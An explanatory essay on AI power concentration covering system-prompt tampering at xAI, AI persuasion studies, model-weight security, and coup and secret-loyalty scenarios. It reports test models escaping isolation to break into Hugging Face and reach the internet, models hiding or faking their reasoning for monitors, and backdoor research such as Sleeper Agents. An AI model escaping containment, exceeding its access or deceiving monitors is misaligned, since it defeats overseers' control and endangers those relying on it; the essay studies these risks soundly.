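The company that runs a chatbot can itself distort what the chatbot tells users. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. This happened because someone had changed Grok's *system prompt*, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before every conversation. The change, made early on 14 May, told Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its internal policies and core values, IT-Online reported.

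xAI called the change unauthorised, and whoever made it had bypassed the review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Neowin noted that xAI didn't disclose who it was. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and it published the system prompts. In July, it reversed another set of prompt changes after Grok posted racist replies (The Decoder, 2025).

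Users discovered the May change within hours because it was so clumsy. A political slant that appears only when people ask about politics is much harder to explain. In October 2026, researchers at Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked models to choose between candidates in nearly 500 US races. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of them, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT leaned towards the Democrats and that the two models disagreed in more than 90 percent of cases. The researchers got these answers through the interface for software developers. The ordinary chatbots declined to give such advice, so the results don't show what most voters would have heard.

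The results also don't show that anyone ordered Grok to favour Republicans. Without access to the web, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that much of the slant came from the sources it found, many of them conservative. But the researchers also noticed that some of their queries contained extra instructions that users can't see. To understand what shapes an answer, outsiders would therefore need to know more than the published system prompt, including how the company trained the model, which sources its search tends to return and what else it adds to a query.

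### How well AI persuades

Control over a chatbot is politically valuable only if the chatbot can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect remained.

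The models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The information strategy also reduced accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o used it, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves may not have helped, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive.

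Restricting access to the largest models would do little to keep persuasive AI from propagandists. In these results, ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points of persuasion, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Companies that know the best training methods could thus gain an advantage. But the researchers also took a small open-weight model and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o.

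The best models now persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them for hours of research. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

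Changing an opinion doesn't necessarily change what someone does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI got people to sign real petitions and donate money, but that its effects on attitudes didn't predict its effects on behaviour. Estimates of how AI affects opinions are therefore a poor guide to how it affects votes.

The best evidence that people overstate the danger comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment on hidden persuasion. Most studies pay participants to discuss politics with a chatbot, which people seldom do on their own. For this experiment, the researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued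 against each user's view of a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would produce a shift of about one percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation a shift of 21 points. Opportunities to persuade were rare, and after five weeks only a third of the users had encountered the topic. The researchers had to add economic news and suggested questions to raise the share to 60 percent.

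How rarely the argument came up explains only part of the result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it because of the instruction, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark persuades far less than a long argument. Users also rated the modified chatbot as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

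Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this size could matter in a close election. But the participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. If a fifth of voters used one company's chatbot that much, a one-point shift among them would move the overall result by only 0.2 points. The experiment changed only the system prompt, on a single issue. A company might shift opinion more by retraining its model or steering which sources it cites.

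The small effect weakens both the fear of a manipulative chatbot and the case for aggressive filtering, because only a serious threat would justify a platform in accepting millions of false alarms. It is less informative about suppression. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could detect it by regularly asking the same questions. Omissions are harder to find because auditors have to know what is missing. In a social media feed, every user sees a different selection, so auditors don't even have a standard answer for comparison.

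## Theft, shared faults and loss of control at the holder

Someone deliberately changed Grok's instructions in May 2025. A holder of advanced AI can also unintentionally harm the people who rely on it, if a thief copies its model, an update goes wrong or the model does something nobody at the company wanted.

A *single point of failure* is one component whose failure brings down everything that relies on it. If all the hospitals in a region use one company's AI to watch their networks for intruders, that company is a single point of failure, and anyone who reads the contracts can see it. A shared fault is harder to spot, because the hospitals might use five companies and still lose all five services at once if those companies rent servers in the same data centre and it fails. A holder normally tries to end failures like these as soon as it notices them, whereas in deliberate abuse the system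 is doing what the person controlling it wants, and that person tries to keep the abuse going. An employee who secretly trains a model to serve an outsider is harder to classify, since the employer is a victim along with its customers.

### How many holders are safest

Adding holders makes a leak more likely and a complete loss of protection less likely. Take *n* holders, each with the same probability *p* of a breach in a given year, independently of the others. A breach leaks the holder's capability to attackers and also disables the defence that the holder provides. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

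1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and the chance that all the defences fail is

*p*ⁿ

If *p* is 5 percent, a single holder has a 5 percent chance of a leak and the same chance of total failure. With five holders, the chance of at least one leak rises to 22.6 percent, while the chance of total failure falls to one in 3.2 million.

One in 3.2 million is far too optimistic, because real breaches aren't independent. Let *c* be the probability of a shared fault that disables every holder at once. If it doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − *c*, the holders can still all fail separately. The chance of total failure is then

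*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

The last column of the table uses a *c* of 2 percent.

| Holders | At least one leak | All defences fail, no shared fault | All defences fail, 2% shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% | 2.0% |

With these invented figures, a second holder raises the risk of a leak by about 4.8 percentage points and lowers the risk of total failure by about 4.7. A third adds another 4.5 points of leak risk but lowers the risk of total failure by only 0.23, so it is worth adding only if total failure would be more than about 19 times as bad as a leak. For a fourth, total failure would have to be roughly 370 times as bad. Making two holders less alike would help more than adding a third. If they could halve *c* to 1 percent, their risk of total failure would fall from 2.2 to 1.2 percent. Adding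 holders could not bring that risk below 2 percent while *c* stayed at 2 percent.

A hospital that buys from one holder loses its protection when that holder fails, however many others there are. If customers split evenly among five holders, an average of 5 percent still lose their protection each year, even without a shared fault. More holders help the hospital only if it can switch in time to one that still works.

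Similar training data raises *c*. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and code, so the models may fail to detect the same kinds of flaw, and an attacker who plants harmful material online may affect several of them. Developers can't yet screen out such material reliably, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states. Common suppliers also raise *c*. Several leading developers use Nvidia's chips, and a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. If the shared fault is a break-in at a common cloud provider, it may leak the models as well as disable them. That would raise the chance of a leak among five holders from 22.6 to 24.2 percent.

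Engineers can lower *c* by using different components. The draft standard requires connections between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. An attacker who knows a flaw in one still has to get past the other.

The probability of a breach varies between holders. It depends on how much a holder spends on security, how many people can reach the model and how badly attackers want it. Suppose four holders each have a 2 percent chance of a breach and a fifth has a 17 percent chance. The average is 5 percent, and if breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 23.4 percent. Without the fifth holder, that chance would fall to 7.8 percent, and a breach of all four remaining holders would still be very unlikely. Which companies hold the capability can therefore matter more than how many do.

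### EternalBlue and the CrowdStrike update

EternalBlue, a hacking tool of the US National Security Agency (NSA), exploited a flaw in Windows that let an attacker take control of a computer over a network without the user clicking on anything. The NSA reportedly used it for about five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and on 12 May attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

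A single leak from one holder caused this damage, even though that holder was an intelligence agency with far more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company. The NSA could still help defenders after the theft, whereas the formulas assume a breach would end that ability. Its warning gave Microsoft's customers 59 days to install a fix that protected their computers from EternalBlue. They would have had years if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

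A stolen AI model could be harder to deal with than a stolen hacking tool. Microsoft's fix closed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but a thief could use a capable model to look for new flaws.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no theft involved. CrowdStrike, one of the security companies in Project Glasswing, sells a program that runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers and watches for intruders. The update contained a new detection rule that made the program look for a 21st item in a list of 20. The program read past the end of the list and crashed, and Windows crashed with it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the computers had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed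 operations.

The airlines and hospitals had little in common except the program. It was a single point of failure for each of them, and a backup computer running the same program was no help. Organisations that used a competitor's product kept working, so having several suppliers did prevent total failure. The crash also shows that a defence can fail without leaking anything, so theft and breakdown need separate probabilities.

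CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1 percent of the computers that crashed, it might have noticed the problem after 85,000 crashes. AI companies that repair their customers' software automatically could take the same precaution, but the computers updated last would remain exposed for longer. Attackers can turn a published fix into an attack before users install it, as the Firefox exploits showed.

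### How well developers protect their models

In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined the five-level scale usually used to rate the security of model weights. The report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

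| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Leading developers are still some way from SL5. The protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 were aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers and did not cover the most capable states. The task force behind the SL5 draft, which includes security engineers from leading developers, wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker that SL5 has to stop as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Some developers have had much more basic problems. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk for the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still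 on researchers' laptops, though this was likely to become less common.

Under the draft standard, the weights would stay in small, isolated parts of a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on outgoing data would make them slow to steal even if every other defence failed. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in just over three minutes at 10 gigabytes per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second. The slower rate is still enough for about 170,000 words of text a second, so researchers could use the model normally.

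The limit is less effective for a model with many users. If one site wrote 20 words a second for each of a million simultaneous users, it would have to send out about 120 megabytes a second. A thief who could use that whole allowance would have the weights in under five hours. A model that only the company's staff use is therefore easier to protect from theft.

The draft also describes security gaps that money can't close quickly. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the computer's main processor to protect data in memory, and chip makers need years to add features that would let the AI chip guarantee that protection alone. Private companies may also be unable to vet their staff thoroughly enough without a government's help.

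Even perfect protection of the weights would leave a developer's methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. Rivals can also learn from a model's outputs.

### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability.

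OpenAI tightened its controls, but on 20 September a research model gained limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its strongest models for a second time, until 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the earlier security upgrades had not been enough. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

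日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the changes OpenAI made after the September problem. Its monitoring system had noticed the problem within 15 minutes, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours. The company now trains its strongest models without an internet connection and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also has its strongest models try to break out of their isolation so that it can find weaknesses first. A model must pass a safety review before staff can use it for ordinary work, and another before release.

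If the central halting system breaks down, the strongest research models stop too. This makes sense in a laboratory, where an unnecessary halt only delays work. But if a model monitoring a hospital's network stopped for the same reason, the hospital would be unprotected. The safest response to a fault therefore depends on whether anyone outside the laboratory relies on the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. If each layer independently fails one time in ten, the formula for total failure gives a one in 10,000 chance that all four fail together. A 1 percent chance that the model can deceive its monitors and also get round the other layers raises this to about one in 100. OpenAI's use of AI to test and monitor AI could create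 such a shared fault if the models have the same blind spots.

Outside checks help because they don't depend on the company's own assumptions. In October, after training had resumed, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents. The company now argues that developers should document why a training run is safe before continuing it, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power remain an aspiration.

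The incidents don't give a value for *p*, since OpenAI didn't report any theft of weights, but they suggest that competition can raise it. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers about inadequate monitoring months before the July break-in. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If a race among five holders raised each one's risk of a breach from 5 to 8 percent, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 22.6 to 34 percent.

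### Whether internal use makes a model safe

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

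The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models. But the incidents OpenAI has disclosed make the claims about containment credible. The companies didn't dismiss the concerns in their replies to Mills. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

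The July break-in supports Anthropic's view. The system mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, so restricting it to internal use would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models in its highest risk category, whether or not the company meant to release them.

Restricting a model to internal use removes some dangers. Criminals can't trick it into helping them, competitors can't train their own models on its answers, and its weights are easier to guard. The danger that the model will act against instructions depends much more on what it can access than on who may use it. A model in a sealed test environment can do little damage unless it breaks out. 日本時事新聞 reports that an OpenAI model can access the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure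 once staff use it for ordinary work. Both are internal use, but the second gives the model many of an employee's opportunities to do harm. The model could also introduce faults into the code for its successors or for the tools that monitor them.

Fewer people can notice problems with an internal model. According to Görgen, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed US government websites, something OpenAI had missed. Releasing a model lets many more people find its faults but also lets those faults do harm in many more places, so giving a few independent testers access is a better way to look for them.

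Outsiders could still benefit from an internal model if the company used it to repair their software. Somebody would have to check the repairs for new flaws, including any the model had inserted deliberately.

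## Deliberate abuse of power by a holder

The leaders of an AI company, or the head of a government that controls an advanced model, could order the model to plant flaws in the software it repairs, or otherwise use it against the people who rely on it. Most abuse of this kind would be limited, such as spying on a competitor. In the extreme case, a few people could use advanced AI to take control of a country and keep it.

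In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define *power* as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They define *extreme power concentration* as a situation in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes too entrenched for anyone to effectively challenge or reverse. A company that used its model to blackmail a hospital would be abusing its power but would fall far short of this definition. A general who seized the capital with AI-controlled drones and lost it a month later wouldn't meet it either, because the general's rule never became entrenched.

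### Sudden seizure and gradual loss of checks

Power can become concentrated without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and economies have served people's interests largely because they needed people to take part. If a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work, for example, a strike that stops half of that work costs it 40 percent of its revenue. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and people's work brings in only 10 percent, the same strike costs it 5 percent. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

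Power can become concentrated without anyone intending it, but a holder can deliberately exploit that power. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, tells a fictional story in which an American company, Apex AI, supplies the AI advisers for the council that oversees the country's AI. When the president wants to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the president quietly drops the idea. The models are subtly biased in Apex's favour, but less advanced models can't detect the bias. By 2035, Apex's executives could seize control of the council, but they don't bother because they already get the decisions they want.

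A coup gives soldiers, judges and voters a clear moment to resist, whereas the president in the story never learns that there was anything to resist. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argued in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that such gradual changes could be as dangerous as deliberate power grabs. They could also make a deliberate power grab more likely, since a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less to lose by cancelling elections.

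### Why rulers have needed other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it.

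Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a check on the abuse of power. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of these people could refuse. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

The essay *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* notes that political scientists often model a coup as a coordination game. Each soldier wants to end up on the winning side, so what he does depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose he gains 5 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 20 by joining one that fails, and gets nothing if he stays out. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above 80 percent. A court ruling or a large protest can push his estimate below that, and the coup may then collapse even though many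 soldiers had been willing to join. An obedient drone would follow orders whatever the chance of success, so a ruling or protest would not deter it in this way.

AI can also make a plot less likely to be reported by reducing the number of people it needs. If a plot needs 100 officers and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 13 percent. If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

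Autocrats depend on subordinates, but a general capable of winning a war is also capable of overthrowing the ruler. Rulers therefore often prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates, and govern badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), based on an article Gunitsky wrote with Bruce Schneier, describes two ways AI might help them. It could monitor officials more closely, or it could replace them. Monitoring requires far less advanced AI, so it is likely to come first.

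Officials can obstruct a ruler's attempt to automate the state, because they still run it until they are replaced. One of Gunitsky's examples is Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared government databases to find corrupt officials. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the system had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012, and that several local governments had switched it off.

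Forethought's argument concerns AI far more capable than today's, able to outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Forethought calculates that if such a system needed no more computation than a human brain, AI companies could run one to ten billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers, compared with a human workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption about computation. As long as people still guide most of the code that AI writes, as they did at Google in October 2026, they can also notice what the code is for.

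### Systems openly loyal to a leader

The most straightforward route to a coup that Forethought describes requires no deception. During a confrontation with a rival power, a country buys AI-controlled robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state wants the robots to obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without specifying which takes priority. Nobody has done anything clearly illegal, but the robots may now carry out an illegal order. In another Forethought scenario, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that prioritize presidential directives and run only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the change.

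Instructing the robots to obey the law doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what the law is while events are under way. Yoon claimed emergency powers under the constitution, and a robot in the commander's place would have had to judge that claim before any court did. Developers could make robots refuse any order whose legality is in doubt, but an army would hesitate to buy a weapon that might refuse unusual orders.

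Heads of government are best placed to take this route because they already have the authority to give orders. Buying AI systems from several suppliers offers some protection if each supplier sets its own limits on what its systems will do, but not if the government writes the same demand for obedience into every contract.

### Secret loyalties

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The system behaves normally until it has an opportunity to help them. A foreign agent or a government official could try to introduce one, but Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest danger, because they might be able to do it without accomplices. A chief executive whose AI systems had already replaced the engineers could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same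 to its successor. Years later, an army might buy one of the descendants, with only the chief executive aware of its secret loyalty.

Hidden dispositions can survive training meant to remove bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour and then trained against it, some models got better at recognising the trigger and behaved well without it, so they looked safer than they were.

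The researchers had put these dispositions there themselves and knew what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden aim without telling them what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer can, and failed. An army that buys access to a model and tests it by asking questions would be in the fourth team's position.

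A coup would require much more than these experiments showed. Writing bad code on a simple signal is much easier than secretly serving one person for years, through many situations and any retraining by the buyer. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a loyalty. But the teams that succeeded were also searching a model no more advanced than their tools. A company with a large lead could use its best model to hide a loyalty from auditors who had only weaker models to search with.

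### Exclusive access to decisive capabilities

A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power directly. Forethought's examples are designing new weapons without human engineers who might alert the authorities, and hacking into robots that the army already uses. The plotters wouldn't have to defeat the whole army, since some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other units didn't intervene. Plotters could also work closer to ordinary politics, using AI to find gaps in a constitution or write propaganda. However, eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot had only a small effect, which suggests that propaganda is the weaker tool.

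Exclusive access would also make the other routes to a coup easier. A head of state could get advice on introducing loyal AI systems without alarming the generals, and a chief executive could get help hiding a system's loyalty from auditors.

Restricting a dangerous model to internal use keeps it from criminals but also creates some of the conditions for this kind of abuse. Employees are still a check on their employer if several hundred of them use the same model and see one another's work. The danger is much greater if the chief executive can run a version without safeguards and delete the records. Forethought therefore wants security inside AI companies to protect against their own senior executives, whereas most of the measures developers have described guard against thieves and the models themselves.

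### How likely researchers think it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter by an author who uses the name nonplus, gives the most specific estimate, about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that probability comes from scenarios involving a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company. Scenarios led by the head of an AI company account for about 8 percent.

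All these figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The second assumption sets aside the possibility that AI takes power for itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that the arguments for the two dangers are almost identical, except that superhuman AI seizes power for a small group in one and for itself in the other. Someone who thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold would count 11.5 percentage points from this estimate towards the overall risk, then add something for the coups that people might attempt with AI they can't fully control.

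The figures combine direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. The model helps keep an author consistent, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate, and small errors in them compound. If a route to power requires three steps, each with a 50 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. At 40 percent per step it is 6.4 percent, and at 60 percent it is 21.6 percent. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide. An author who makes one prediction about the whole future also can't build a track record that would show whether to trust it, as a weather forecaster can. The order of the routes deserves more weight than the percentages because others can examine the reason for it, which is that a company's leader has to get past a government, while a head of government is already inside it.

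The cutoff of 25 people also affects the result. If 200 officials and executives ran the world together, this wouldn't count, though life for everyone else might be much the same as under 25.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study, conducted in late 2025, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the period up to late 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

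| | Power centralisation | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity (1–5), no additional measures | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe, no additional measures | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| 95% range for that chance | 12.1–24.8% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe with practical measures | 11% | 12% |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5% | 21.6% |

The experts were about as worried about power centralisation as about AI's dangerous capabilities, and the ranges overlap too much to rank one above the other. Limiting dangerous capabilities to fewer people could therefore worsen a risk that concerned the experts about as much. They also expected practical measures to help slightly less against power centralisation than against dangerous capabilities. One expert explained that the organisations that develop AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits,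 which is hard to undo by technical means.

The 18 percent covers more than the chance of a coup, because the study's description of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as lasting authoritarian rule. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime already costs about five times that damage threshold every year. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe from power centralisation without expecting anyone to seize power. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, up to 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

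### Whether governments and rivals would stop it

A government has police, courts and an army, so it can usually stop a company, as the June 2026 suspension showed. This is the main reason nonplus gives for the low figure for company leaders. But officials can stop a company only if they notice the danger in time, which is harder when the company keeps its most capable models internal.

A government's power over companies does not protect against abuse if the head of government is the one who wants more power, or has agreed to cooperate with the company. Legislators, judges and soldiers would then have to stop the abuse, as they did in South Korea, but their ability to refuse is in question. Whether a government is still a safer holder than a company also depends on factors such as how well each can protect a model from theft.

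Rivals would also resist, because hardly anyone, including most people who are powerful today, would gain from a world run by somebody else. 80,000 Hours counts this among its reasons for optimism. In June, Cotra described the leading companies as only a few months apart, which means that each could soon match the others' capabilities. Rivals of similar strength are a good defence against exclusive access, since they can fix the flaws that a plotter's model would exploit and help the authorities look for secret loyalties.

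Competing AI companies are a weaker defence against a coup by someone who controls the army's own systems. If five companies have equally good models but the army runs its drones on only one of them, the other four models control none of the drones. Forethought therefore expects the risk to be serious even with several equally capable companies, but much higher if one project is far ahead.

Even a very large lead doesn't have to end in catastrophe. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to take over the world. 80,000 Hours concedes that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one would still be far from ruling the world. Davidson and colleagues reply that anyone with that aim might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI,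 then use its resources to extend their control.

The American nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence than it seems about how a holder of advanced AI would behave, because in 1945 American leaders had few bombs and still needed soldiers, taxpayers and voters, many of whom wanted the troops to come home. Forethought is worried about a ruler who no longer needs such people. That ruler might be kind, but nobody could correct their mistakes, or remove them from power if they were cruel. Dictatorships have often changed course when the dictator died, but Stead and Hobbs warn that AI systems could go on enforcing a leader's values after the leader's death.

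## The comparison with the military-industrial complex

The United States has relied on a small group of private suppliers for its security since the early Cold War. In his televised farewell address on 17 January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower warned about the power of the armed forces and their suppliers, which together he called the military-industrial complex. Several critics of the AI industry have borrowed the idea. The danger Eisenhower described is milder than a coup, but it can arise without anyone breaking the law.

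### Eisenhower's two warnings

Eisenhower thought the country needed its arms industry. In the speech, which the National Archives reproduces as *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said that the United States had managed without one until the Second World War because makers of ploughshares could also make swords when necessary, but that modern war left no time for this. The country now had a permanent arms industry and three and a half million people working directly in defence, and it spent more on the military each year than all American corporations earned in net income. Eisenhower still warned against the military-industrial complex's "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

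An industry can gain political influence without conspiring or even trying to. If a town's main employer makes bomber engines, the town's voters will probably elect someone who wants more bombers, and that person may sincerely believe the country needs them.

Eisenhower's other, less famous warning was about research. He feared that government money would dominate the universities, with scientists choosing topics because there was a contract for them. He also feared the reverse, that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". This can happen when officials can't judge the experts' advice. The second fear fits AI better, since private investors pay for most of the work and the leading experts work for companies.

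### The garrison state and the power elite

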